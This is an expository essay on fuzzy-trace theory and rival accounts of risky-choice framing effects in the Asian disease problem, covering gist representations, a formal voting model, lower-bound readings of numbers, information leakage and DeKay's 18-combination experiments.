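Fuzzy-trace theory is an account of how people interpret a description before they choose. The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed it from research on memory, and in 1991 they published tests of it against prospect theory. They kept prospect theory's reference point, which Reyna (2023), in *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*, calls crucial to all their work because the wording still determines whether people see gains or losses. But she and Brainerd reject the idea that the curved value function and the probability weights produce the framing effect. In their view, most readers of the disease problem choose between "some" and "none" rather than weighing 200 lives against a one-third chance of 600.

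### Two memories of one message

A verbatim representation is a memory of the exact words, numbers or pictures. The gist is the meaning a person takes from them. Someone who hears "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table" may remember both sentences and may also infer that the bird is under the table, which neither sentence states.

Psychologists who studied language used to assume that people extract the gist of a sentence from the remembered words and then forget the words. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, argues that people form memories of gist and wording separately and roughly in parallel. If gist came from remembered wording, people who recognised a sentence they had heard should also be more likely to wrongly recognise a new sentence that follows from it. Reyna and Kiernan found no such link when they tested people after a short interval. They did find one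 a week later, presumably because people had forgotten the wording and were judging both sentences by their meaning. When the researchers repeated the sentences and tested people sooner, the link turned negative, because people who remembered the original clearly could use it to reject the new sentence.

Other experiments also separate the two memories. People respond faster to "nurse" after "doctor" appears, even when "doctor" appears too briefly for them to remember seeing it, so meaning can register without wording. Nonsense syllables have wording but no meaning. People who study them soon stop falsely recognising similar syllables, whereas false memories based on meaning last.

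Precise memory can even interfere with reasoning. In some problems, the numbers were misleading, but people could find the right answer from the general meaning. People reasoned better when the experimenters removed the numbers, and those who remembered the numbers less accurately also did better.

This is good evidence that people hold two representations of one message, but it doesn't show which one guides a choice. The students who answered the disease problem could see the numbers and didn't need to remember anything. Reyna holds that people work from their mental representations even when the information is still visible, but only experiments on choice can establish that.

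### From "some" and "none" to a choice

Gist comes at several levels. The simplest, categorical gist, distinguishes only something from nothing, as in "some people are saved" and "nobody is saved". Ordinal gist also distinguishes more from less. Exact quantities are more precise still, and they include the expected value, which adults and even young children work out roughly without being asked. People take in all the levels at once, but they tend to rely on the simplest one that separates the options, which Reyna calls the fuzzy-processing preference. *Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory* (Broniatowski and Reyna, 2015) gives the example of two medical treatments, one with a 20% chance of death and the other with 10%. Both carry some risk, so categorical gist doesn't separate them, and a patient has to notice that one risk is higher.

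In the disease problem, the categories are enough:

| Frame | Gist of the sure option | Gist of the gamble | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Some people are saved | Some people are saved, or none are | Sure option |
| Loss | Some people die | Some people die, or none do | Gamble |

In each frame, the gamble and the sure option share one possibility, so the choice depends on the gamble's other possibility, which is that nobody is saved in one frame and that nobody dies in the other. The exact probabilities don't matter at this level because people represent outcomes as possible, not as more or less probable, according to Reyna (2018) in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*. The finer levels of representation don't favor the opposite choice, because a higher chance of saving fewer people looks about as good as a lower chance of saving more, and the expected values are equal.

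The gist alone doesn't produce a preference, because someone who cared nothing for the 600 people could read the options this way and have no reason to pick either. The theory therefore adds a value that people keep in long-term memory in an equally simple form: saving some people is better than saving none, and nobody dying is better than some people dying. People recall this value when they read the problem and apply it to the gist. The value isn't enough without the gist either, because someone who held it but compared only the expected number of survivors would get 200 for both options.

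This distinction between values and representations makes the theory relevant to missing attitudes. The students plainly valued saving lives before the experiment, and that value is the same in both frames. Only their representation of the problem changes, so the reversal comes from applying one lasting value to two readings of the problem. It is a further question whether such a general value counts as an attitude to the choice the students faced.

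Unlike prospect theory, fuzzy-trace theory in its simplest form predicts that the framing effect persists even when the gamble is very likely or very unlikely to succeed, because the contrast between some and none is the same at any odds. The evidence on this prediction is inconclusive. Reyna acknowledges that changing the probabilities has had opposite effects in different experiments and has only sometimes altered the difference between frames. Some of these experiments also changed the amounts at stake.

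### Framing without numbers

If people choose by gist, they should show a framing effect even when the problem contains no numbers. Reyna and Brainerd tested this by replacing numbers with vague words. They removed the probabilities from some problems, the outcomes from others, and both from a third set. In the gain frame, the options then read roughly as follows:

| Numbers removed | Sure option | Gamble |
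|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 200 saved | Some probability of saving 600, and a higher probability of saving none |
| Outcomes | Some saved | 1/3 probability of saving many, and 2/3 probability of saving none |
| Both | Some saved | Some probability that some are saved, and some probability that none are |

The framing effect appeared in all three conditions and was largest when both kinds of number were missing. Reyna concludes that it cannot depend on how people perceive numerical quantities. She grants that a supporter of prospect theory could explain why gains and losses still differ without numbers, but thinks it much harder to explain why the difference grows. A dislike of vagueness doesn't explain the results either, because people sometimes preferred the vaguer option and still had strong preferences when both options were vague.

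The experiment shows that a frame can sway people without precise numbers. The growth of the effect is weaker evidence than it seems. In the version with no numbers, the wording doesn't indicate that the gamble could save more people than the sure option. If a reader takes "some" to mean the same number throughout, then in the gain frame the sure option is at least as good whatever happens, and in the loss frame the gamble is. Any theory on which people want more survivors would then predict a large effect. The conditions that keep half of the numbers are a better test, because there the gamble still offers a chance of saving more people in return for its risk.

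Reyna also found that the framing effect disappears when people learn that their choice will be carried out many times. A theory based on "some" and "none" should predict this, because over many rounds a gamble with a one-third chance of success is almost certain to save somebody, so "none saved" is no longer a real possibility. But repetition also brings the gamble's average result close to that of the sure option, so a person who thought only about totals would have little reason to prefer either one.

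### The formal model

For many years the theory predicted which option people would favour, but not how many would choose it. David Broniatowski and Reyna turned it into a mathematical model, first in conference papers and then in *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018).

The model places each possible outcome on a plane, with the amount along one axis and its probability along the other. The whole plane represents "some", and the line where the amount is zero represents "none". A 10% chance of winning nothing fits both categories. In the model, people use the narrowest category that fits, so they interpret this outcome as "none". The model ranks the categories by how good they are in a separate ordering, because the category that best describes an outcome isn't necessarily a good one.

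Each level of representation then casts a vote of −1 for the sure option, +1 for the gamble, or 0 for a tie:

- The categorical level votes for the option whose category is more valued.
- The ordinal level votes only if one option is better in some respect and worse in none.
- The interval level, which uses the exact numbers, votes for the higher expected value.

A tie at one level leaves the decision to the others. Broniatowski and Reyna (2016), in *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, convert the votes into the probability of choosing the gamble:

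P = 1 / [1 + e^−(a·x + b)]

Here x is the list of three votes, a is the weight given to each, and b is a general taste for risk. In their example, people choose between $180 for certain and a 90% chance of $250. The categorical vote goes to the sure $180, the ordinal vote is a tie, and the interval vote goes to the gamble, which is worth $225 on average. With weights of 1, the votes cancel, and a b of 0.25 gives a 56% chance that someone will gamble.

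For the disease problem, Broniatowski and Reyna estimated from earlier experiments that a is about 0.89 and b about 0.22. The formula then gives these shares, including for shortened versions of the gamble:

| Description of the gamble | Frame | Votes (categorical, ordinal, interval) | Predicted share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete gamble | Gain | −1, 0, 0 | 34% |
| Complete gamble | Loss | +1, 0, 0 | 75% |
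| Zero component removed | Gain | 0, 0, 0 | 55% |
| Zero component removed | Loss | 0, 0, 0 | 55% |
| Non-zero component removed | Gain | −1, −1, 0 | 17% |
| Non-zero component removed | Loss | +1, +1, 0 | 88% |

The first two predictions are close to the 28% and 78% that Tversky and Kahneman found. That agreement is worth little by itself, because a model with two adjustable numbers can match any two percentages exactly. (An a of about 1.1 and a b of about 0.16 would do it.)

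The predictions in the other rows are riskier for fuzzy-trace theory. The zero component is the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved or nobody dies. Without it, the choice is between 200 people saved and a one-third chance that 600 are saved, or between 400 deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. This removes the contrast between some and none, so fuzzy-trace theory predicts no framing effect. Prospect theory predicts that the effect will not change, because the zero component adds nothing to its scores. If the description leaves out the non-zero component instead, only the contrast remains, and fuzzy-trace theory predicts a larger effect. Prospect theory could accommodate that result, so removing the zero component is the sharper test. The test is fair only if people still know what the shortened description omits, so Reyna and Brainerd supplied the missing part in the instructions.

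The model also covers people who resist the frame. People who are good with numbers can work out the alternative description for themselves, and the model predicts that they will choose according to their taste for risk, while everyone else will follow the frame. When people see both versions of a problem, those with a high need for cognition (a disposition toward effortful thinking) tend to notice the resemblance and give the same answer to both.

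Broniatowski and Reyna checked this against three experiments in which the same people answered in both frames. In the largest, by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, 202 of 292 people chose the same option both times, 73 switched in the usual direction and 17 switched the other way. The model predicted 205, 69 and 18. Its predictions for the other two experiments were less accurate, but the errors were small enough to be due to chance. Broniatowski and Reyna inferred the size of the "numerate" group, 59%, from the shares choosing each option in other experiments, not from a test of numeracy. The fit therefore shows that the account is possible, but not that the people who resisted the frame were the ones who could do the arithmetic.

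Across a larger collection of published work, Broniatowski and Reyna report that the model correctly predicted 82 of 88 comparisons between gain and loss conditions, and 153 of 170 individual conditions. The collection included 16 variations on the standard problems, some of which enlarge the effect and some of which eliminate it. In their 2016 paper, they score the model's fit on a scale from 0%, for assuming that everyone tosses a coin, to 100%, for fitting each experiment separately. With the same values of a and b for every experiment, the model scored about 72%. Letting the values vary with things like nationality, age and a country's mathematics scores raised this to about 89%.

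The version with equal weights omits part of the verbal theory. Reyna says that most people go with the gist when it conflicts with the exact numbers, but equal votes cancel out. The votes also ignore the size of an advantage. If the gamble offered a one-third chance of saving 630 people, its expected value would be 210, and this advantage of ten lives over the sure option would count as much as an advantage of a hundred. Reyna does report that the substitution weakens people's preference for the sure option, so they evidently use the numbers, though the equal votes simplify how they do so.

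The Allais problem shows why the weights matter. The economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1953 as a challenge to expected utility theory, and it has two parts:

- In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise get nothing.

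Many people take the sure $1 million in the first part and the chance of $5 million in the second. The second part is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, which should make no difference under the standard theory. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch by gist. The first choice is between getting some money and getting either some money or none, so people take the sure option. In the second choice, both options could leave people with nothing. Since the options fall into the same category, people compare them at the ordinal level, where $5 million is clearly more than $1 million and a 10% chance is much the same as an 11% chance.

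This account applies the rule from the disease problem to money instead of lives. But the gamble in the first part is worth $390,000 more on average than the sure million, so the vote based on expected value favors the gamble, while the gist favors the sure million. With equal weights and the values of a and b used above, the model predicts that about 55% of people will take the gamble. It can explain why so many prefer the sure million only if the categorical vote has more weight than the others, as the verbal theory implies.

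### Gist and the attitudes of health psychology

Reyna and her colleagues distinguish gist from attitudes as health psychologists usually measure them. Two widely used theories, the theory of reasoned action and the theory of planned behaviour, define an attitude as a positive or negative evaluation of a behaviour, such as getting vaccinated. Both are among the theories in which people weigh how good or bad each result would be by how likely it seems. Researchers often measure such attitudes on continuous scales.

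Reyna, Edelson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, object to the idea that people make these fine calculations. One person may decide about a flu vaccine from the gist that its risk is essentially nil and its benefit high. Another may think that they feel fine now, and that after a vaccine they would either feel fine or not. This second gist has the same form as the gain frame of the disease problem, and it favours doing nothing. On this account, both people may value their health equally, and the second person's refusal doesn't show that they care less about falling ill.

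Fuzzy-trace theory treats values separately, as "gist principles" such as "saving lives is good". Reyna and colleagues say these correspond roughly to the social norms in the older theories. But people hold gist principles as their own, while a norm can work through pressure to conform, even against a person's own view.

To compare the approaches, they surveyed 722 students and 185 community members. Participants rated the overall risks of the flu vaccine as none, low, medium or high, and did the same for its benefits. They also estimated the probability of specific harms from 0% to 100%, and rated their agreement with principles such as not hurting others by giving them the flu. With the gist measures included, the statistical models accounted for 62% of the variation in vaccination intentions among the students and 80% in the community sample. For vaccination in the past year, the figures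 were 37% and 59%. Knowledge and other factors contributed to these totals, but adding the gist measures raised them significantly.

The survey supports the practical claim that crude questions can be very informative, but it is less clear that they measure something other than an attitude. Someone who says that a vaccine has high benefits and no risks has expressed a favourable attitude to it in Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade's sense. Gist differs from attitudes only if attitudes are understood as sums of finely graded expectations. The behaviour had also already happened before the survey, so some people may have judged the vaccine safe because they had taken it without trouble.

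### Whether gist explains the choices or redescribes them

A sceptic can object that nobody observes a gist. The theorist sees people choose the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other, infers that they read the options as "some" and "none", and offers this reading as the explanation. The theory also leaves the theorist room to adjust the gist. Reyna says that a 20% chance of rain is low but a 20% chance of a heart attack is high, and that people can treat a small amount as nil. In the second Allais problem, 10% and 11% have to count as the same. With enough freedom of this kind, a theorist could find a gist to suit almost any choice.

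Reyna replies that the gist is derived from a rule based on research on memory and language, not guessed to fit the results. The rule is to take the simplest meaningful distinction that separates the options. In the disease problem, the rule leaves little freedom because the description itself mentions the possibility that nobody is saved. It leaves more at the ordinal level, where somebody has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

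The better reply is to measure gist separately from the choices it should explain. In *How representations of number and numeracy predict decision paradoxes*, Reyna and Brust-Renck (2020) tested two samples, of 978 and 957 people, on their grasp of the difference between "some" and "none" and between higher and lower. Scores helped to predict who would show the Allais pattern, even after controlling for numerical skill and intelligence. They also helped to predict who would make a common but odder judgment, rating a bet with a 7/36 chance of winning $9 as more attractive when the other 29/36 chance is of losing five cents than when it is of winning nothing. Skill with exact numbers instead predicted choosing the numerically superior option.

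Ratings provide another check because they don't require people to pick an option. In *Explaining Risky Choices with Judgments* (2021), Reyna, Brainerd and colleagues found that people rated a chance of losing nothing as much better than a chance of gaining nothing. Prospect theory gives both a value of zero. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts the difference, because losing nothing is better than losing something, while gaining nothing is worse than gaining something.

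More evidence comes from a task that other researchers designed for their own purposes. People see a gamble with several equally likely outcomes, for instance $75, $35, $0, −$25 and −$75, and decide which outcome to improve by $15. Adding the money to the $0 turns no gain into some gain, whereas adding it to the −$75 only makes a loss smaller. In an experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues, 69% chose to improve the middle outcome when this raised the chance of winning something, and 41% when it did not. Reyna, Müller and Edelson (2023), in *Critical tests of fuzzy trace theory in brain and behavior*, argue that prospect theory cannot explain this difference or the eye movements recorded as people decided. They applied fuzzy-trace theory to these results only afterwards, and Reyna herself has insisted that explaining a known result counts for less than predicting it. However, they did not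 have to alter the theory's rule to explain the results.

These findings answer the objection that gist is only another name for the choices. They don't show how any particular person understood the disease problem, because a test of how well someone grasps "some" and "none" doesn't record the gist they formed while reading it. They also don't confirm every part of the model. Shiyu Dou, who has studied framing with DeKay, describes a simpler gist-based model that makes the same predictions as Broniatowski and Reyna's. If that is right, the choices support the idea that people respond to a contrast between something and nothing, but they can't show that people reach it through three levels of representation, each counting as one vote.

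## Whether the two descriptions say the same thing

Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory both assume that someone who reads "200 people will be saved" learns the same facts as someone who reads "400 people will die". On the fourth view of the disease problem, they learn different facts. If the two sentences lead readers to expect different results, people who prefer A in one frame and D in the other may be applying an ordinary attitude, such as wanting as many people as possible to survive, to different expectations. Their answers would then be consistent, and explaining them would not require a special theory of attitudes.

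### What the sure option leaves out

Only the sure option is incomplete. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and "400 people will die" doesn't mention the other 200, but both versions of the gamble account for all 600 people whatever happens. Kühberger argues that the omissions could cause the framing effect, because readers may infer something about the people left out.

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, suggests that people may infer "at least" before the numbers in the descriptions. He calls the usual argument that A and C are the same programme "proof by arithmetic". The subtraction works only if the numbers are exact, but the descriptions don't contain the word "exactly", and people often use a number as a minimum. For example, someone who says they have $20 for a taxi may well have $25.

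Suppose readers treat the number in the sure option as a minimum and guess that the true figure is 50 higher. In the gain frame, they expect programme A to save 250 people, compared with an average of 200 for the gamble. In the loss frame, they expect programme C to leave 450 people dead and 150 alive, while the gamble still saves 200 on average. Anyone who wants the most survivors will choose A and D. Psychologists call this explanation the lower-bounding hypothesis. It allows a single set of utilities to produce the usual pattern of choices, which is impossible if A and C mean the same thing.

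In 2014, Mandel tested the idea with a problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After people had chosen, he asked whether they had taken "200" or "400" to mean at least, exactly or at most that number. Of those asked, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. Seventy-six percent of people had chosen the option that was better given how they had read both.

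Mandel also completed the sure options, so that they mentioned both the 200 who would live and the 400 who would not. The share answering "at least" fell to 24%, while 59% answered "exactly" and 17% "at most". The frame no longer affected people's choices.

Giving people a reason for the numbers can also change how they read them. When Mandel explained that only 200 vaccines would be available, 71% of the gain-frame group took "200" to mean at most 200, and 64% of the loss-frame group took "400" to mean at least 400. These two readings describe the same range of outcomes, so the groups should make similar choices. In 1996, Jou and colleagues found no framing effect when they gave people this explanation.

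These results show that many people don't read the problem as its designers intended, even though the story describes the estimates as exact. They are weaker evidence that people's reading of the problem causes their choice. People reported their reading after choosing, and someone who had just picked the sure rescue had a motive to say it would save at least 200. The people who answered "exactly" were also a minority of the sample, and researchers can easily miss a real effect in a small group.

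The hypothesis also explains money gambles poorly. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, think it implausible that people read a sure gain or loss in a money gamble as a minimum. Few people offered a sure 500 would expect 600. Yet people in all 19 countries of the 2019 replication switched between caution and gambling depending on whether a problem presented the same final sums as gains or as losses. Lower-bound readings could still explain the disease problem, but the money problems would need another explanation.

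McKenzie and colleagues describe another argument, made by Geurts in 2011, that doesn't depend on how people read the numbers. Geurts pointed out that the two sentences can't be synonyms, because calling the rescue of 200 people good is not the same as calling the deaths of 400 good. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this difference makes it rational to choose differently if both sentences convey the same information. But Geurts's point fits Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade's claim that people have attitudes toward things as they represent them.

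### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two sentences can also be true in exactly the same circumstances and still lead a listener to different conclusions, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. A cup that is half full is also half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full a moment ago.

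The chapter *Framing effects and rationality* describes an experiment in which each participant rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that both kinds could give the same result. When black came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected.

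Listeners can infer a cup's earlier state from how it is described. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to set down the cup that had started full. Speakers' opinions also affect their wording. People who read about an excellent research team were more likely to report its record as a number of successes than people who read about a terrible team with the same record.

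The inference follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener, such as a treatment being better than the usual one. If speakers are more likely to say "80% survive" when C is true than when it is false, then hearing "80% survive" should make the listener more confident of C than hearing "20% die" would.

This explains framing effects well when people judge one thing by one percentage, such as meat labelled 95% fat-free. Many people also seem to accept the reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues asked people about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart made it obvious that the two statements are equivalent. Just over half of participants still thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her.

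The evidence for the disease problem is thinner. Sher and McKenzie showed people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Suppose a committee member initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to favour either programme. Hearing "saved" should raise the probability that the speaker favours the sure option to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.48), or about 63%. Hearing "die" should lower it to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.52), or about 27%. A committee member who trusts the speaker then has some reason to choose as the students did.

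However, these speakers usually described the gamble in a mixed frame, as a 1/3 chance that 600 people live and a 2/3 chance that 600 die. The disease problem instead puts both options in the same frame, and nobody has established that speakers who do this tend to favour the sure option when they say "saved". Sher and McKenzie concluded that they did not know whether such information matters in risky choices. Seventeen years later, McKenzie and colleagues still considered the question open.

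### Comparing the good and bad parts of each option

Incomplete descriptions could also sway people who have no mistaken expectations. In 2015, Tombu and Mandel proposed the explicated valence account, in which people compare how positive or negative the stated parts of each option are. In the gain frame, the stated part of the sure option is good, while the gamble has a good part and a bad part. In the loss frame, the stated part of the sure option is bad, while the gamble is again mixed. People prefer good to mixed and mixed to bad, so they choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

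DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned this into a score. A description scores +1 if it states only the good part of an option, −1 if it states only the bad part and 0 if it states both. The gamble's score minus the sure option's score predicts how attractive the gamble will be:

- Gain frame: 0 − (+1) = −1, which favours the sure option.
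- Loss frame: 0 − (−1) = +1, which favours the gamble.

On this account, as in fuzzy-trace theory, people ignore the exact numbers. But they need only respond to whether the words report good news or bad, without contrasting "some" with "none". This is close to what a sceptic about attitudes would propose, that people habitually pick whichever option sounds more pleasant. People who choose an option because they expect more than 200 survivors care about survivors, but choosing it because its description contains no bad news shows much less about what they care about.

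### Removing parts of the gamble

Researchers can test these accounts by shortening the gamble. Kühberger and Tanner did so in 2010 with 558 people from the United States, Germany and other parts of Europe, who each answered four environmental problems. In one, a kidney disease threatened 12 species of fish. The sure option would save four species, and the gamble had a 1/3 chance of saving all 12. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, report how often people chose the gamble:

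| Description of the gamble | Gain frame | Loss frame | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% | +31 |
| Zero component removed | 52% | 48% | −4 |
| Non-zero component removed | 23% | 78% | +55 |

Removing the zero component eliminated the framing effect, and removing the non-zero component enlarged it. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts both results, but prospect theory predicts that removing the zero component should have no effect.

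The explicated valence account and the lower-bounding hypothesis can explain the same figures. Without the zero component, both options are described only by good outcomes in the gain frame and only by bad outcomes in the loss frame, so their scores are equal. The shortened gamble is also ambiguous. "A 1/3 probability that all 12 species survive" leaves out what happens otherwise, so a reader may hope that a few species survive even then. In the loss frame, a reader may similarly fear that some species die even if the worst doesn't happen. Both options then have an unstated upside in the gain frame and an unstated downside in the loss frame, so neither gains an advantage. The experiment is therefore good evidence against prospect theory's treatment of zero, but it doesn't favour gist over its other rivals.

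Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and confirmed the main findings. The findings also held in two further samples. One sample of 892 people saw gambles with probabilities of 25%, 47% and 72%. Another, of 906, saw some problems in which the gamble's expected value was about 0.8 or 1.2 times that of the sure option. So the findings don't depend on a one-third chance or on options with equal expected values.

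### Making the numbers exact

According to the lower-bounding hypothesis, people choose differently because they read "200" as "at least 200", so adding "exactly" should remove the framing effect. If people instead respond to gist or to good and bad news, the word should make no difference, because "exactly 200 people will be saved" still mentions only a rescue.

Mandel tried this in another of his 2014 experiments. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 16. This reduction was not statistically significant, as Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson observed in *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada that discussed the paper before its formal publication. With only about 38 people in each condition, the margin of error on the 16-point gap is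 about 22 points either way, so the true effect could have been zero or as large as before.

Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". They also found it with Mandel's preferred measure, a rating of how strongly people favoured one option. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among his 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 lives, but only 25% did when it was described as letting 400 people die.

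DeKay recounts that Chick, Reyna and Corbin removed the ambiguity in a different way in 2016, by training people to fill in whatever an option's description left out. The framing effect survived. It disappeared when they left the zero component out of the gamble's description, and grew when they left out the non-zero component. These people knew what the missing words would have been, so ambiguity can't easily explain why the effect depended on which words were left out. DeKay concludes that an ambiguity affecting the two frames differently may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary.

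These experiments are strong evidence that lower-bound readings do not fully explain framing effects. They are not evidence against the explicated valence account or fuzzy-trace theory, because the sure options in the experiments still stated only one side of the outcome.

### Testing every combination

Most earlier experiments had compared a few convenient wordings. The sure option and the gamble can each be described by its good part, its bad part or both, which gives nine combinations in each frame and 18 in all. DeKay and Dou tested all 18 on 906 people online and 521 students. A framing effect remained even when both options had complete descriptions, and it was about half as large as the standard effect. This contradicted earlier research, but the earlier comparison had included only 97 people and had always presented the sure option first.

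DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. He matched the sample to census figures for gender, race, region and income, but it included too few people with no education beyond high school. He assigned each person to one of the 18 combinations and gave them four problems, with 3,000 people, 24,000 acres of crops, $15,000 or 7,200 animals at risk. The gamble's better outcome had a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and either option could come first. The comparison of complete descriptions included 477 people, nearly five times as many as before.

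The following pairs show how much the wording controls the result. The figures are the shares of choices in which people took the gamble:

| What the descriptions state | Gain frame | Loss frame | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pair: one side of the sure option, complete gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 |
| Standard sure option, gamble without its non-zero component | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 |
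| Standard sure option, gamble without its zero component | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| Sure option stated only as "400 are not saved" or "200 do not die", complete gamble | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |

The standard effect is smaller than it was in 1981. Prospect theory, with the values measured in 1992, implies that people should mostly gamble in the loss frame, but just over half of the choices there still went to the sure option. The loss frame did shift choices toward the gamble, as the theory predicts.

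Leaving out the zero component again removed the usual effect, and leaving out the non-zero component tripled it. In the last pair, the effect reversed: people gambled more when the sure option was "400 people are not saved" than when it was "200 people do not die", although the first uses the word "saved" and the second uses "die". The reversal is a problem for any theory in which those words alone produce the effect. It fits the explicated valence account, because the first sentence is bad news and the second is good.

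In the complete pair, by contrast, both frames state what happens to everyone, and each contains one piece of good news and one of bad. The lower-bounding hypothesis, the explicated valence account and fuzzy-trace theory all predict no difference between the frames, yet people gambled ten percentage points more often in the loss frame. The difference was statistically significant overall, in three of the four problems, and regardless of which option came first. It also appeared with incomplete descriptions. The two frames can be matched in nine ways so that they state the same parts of each option. People gambled more often in the loss frame in all nine, and the difference was significant in seven.

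Mandel and others had reported no effect with complete descriptions, but most of their comparisons involved fewer than 100 people. A study with 50 people in each frame, making one choice each, would detect a difference of ten percentage points only about one time in five. Most of the earlier studies also took place outside the United States, so the participants differed too, but the small samples alone could account for the failures to find an effect.

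### The rescaled model

DeKay compared several versions of each account by how well they fitted the choices in all 18 combinations. He used three versions of fuzzy-trace theory because it doesn't specify how people compare "some people are not saved" with "nobody is saved". Broniatowski and Reyna's rules imply that "nobody is saved" is the better of the two, which DeKay considers counterintuitive. His other versions treat them as tied or reverse the order.

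In the table, a lower score means a better fit, after a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The last column shows the frame's remaining effect after accounting for the model's predictions. A value of 0.78 means the loss frame multiplies the odds of gambling by about 2.2.

| Model | Fit without a separate effect of frame | Effect of frame left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy-trace theory, "nobody is saved" better | 7750.3 | 0.79 |
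| Fuzzy-trace theory, tied | 7600.4 | 0.50 |
| Fuzzy-trace theory, "some are not saved" better | 7581.0 | 0.52 |
| Explicated valence, scored −1, 0 or +1 | 7619.2 | 0.78 |
| Lower-bounding, with separate weights for the two options | 7600.4 | 0.79 |
| Explicated valence, rescaled | 7527.4 | −0.06 |

Every model captured much of the pattern, but only the rescaled one left no significant effect of the frame. It starts from an intuition of Kühberger and Tanner's, that "some people will not be saved" sounds less terrible than "no one will be saved". In DeKay's problems, phrases such as "not saved" and "do not die" appear only in the sure options. He assumed that these negations are milder than the plain statements in the gambles, and adjusted the sure option's score v with a factor f:

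Gain frame: f × v + (1 − f)

Loss frame: f × v − (1 − f)

If f is 1, nothing changes. If f is below 1, "400 people are not saved" becomes less negative than −1, and "200 people do not die" becomes less positive than +1. A complete sure option has a v of 0, so it scores 1 − f in the gain frame and −(1 − f) in the loss frame, while the complete gamble scores 0 in both. "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved" combines plain good news with softened bad news, so it sounds slightly good, while "400 people die and 200 people do not die" sounds slightly bad because its good news is softened instead. The model therefore predicts a framing effect under complete descriptions that is 1 − f times as large as the standard one.

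No theory specifies how much milder a negation is, and DeKay had no ratings of the phrases to measure it, so he estimated f from the choices. If negations are mild, switching the sure option from its good part to its bad part should change people's choices less than the same switch in the gamble. It did in both frames. In the gain frame, switching the sure option when the gamble was complete changed the share of people who gambled by 11 points, and switching the gamble when the sure option was complete changed it by 26. In the loss frame, the changes were 22 and 36 points. Using all the choices together, DeKay estimated f at 0.61.

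With that value, the effect under complete descriptions should be 39% as large as the standard effect. In percentage points, it was 42% as large. This agreement is limited evidence for the model, because DeKay fitted f to the same choices, including those between complete descriptions, and had not registered the model before collecting the data. He tested it better by applying 0.61 to the two samples from 2024, which he had not used to estimate f. The model again left no significant framing effect unexplained and fitted better than the other versions of explicated valence and fuzzy-trace theory, so the factor probably doesn't just reflect the peculiarities of one sample. These results don't show that people find "not saved" milder than "none saved", but researchers could check this by asking people to rate the phrases.

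### Whether framing is only missing information

Lower-bound readings seem to explain only part of the framing effect that DeKay found with complete descriptions. In Mandel's study, 24% of participants still answered "at least" when the descriptions were complete, compared with 64% when they were standard. A supporter of the lower-bounding hypothesis could argue that the effect is proportional to the number of such readers, which would leave 24/64, or 38%, of it, close to what DeKay found. But this calculation leaves out the participants who answered "at most", whose share rose from 6% to 17%. They should show the opposite effect, because saving at most 200 people is worse than letting at most 400 die. Subtracting them from the "at least" readers in both conditions leaves (24 − 17)/(64 − 6), or about 12% of the standard effect, which is well below DeKay's result. The second calculation assumes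 that both kinds of reader respond equally strongly.

Missing information is therefore very probably not the only cause of framing effects. People still respond to the frame when the number is "exactly 200", when they have learned to fill in the gaps, and when the descriptions leave nothing out. Missing information may still contribute, though. Completing both descriptions cut the effect from about 24 points to 10, so up to 14 points could come from what readers infer about the people the sure option doesn't mention.

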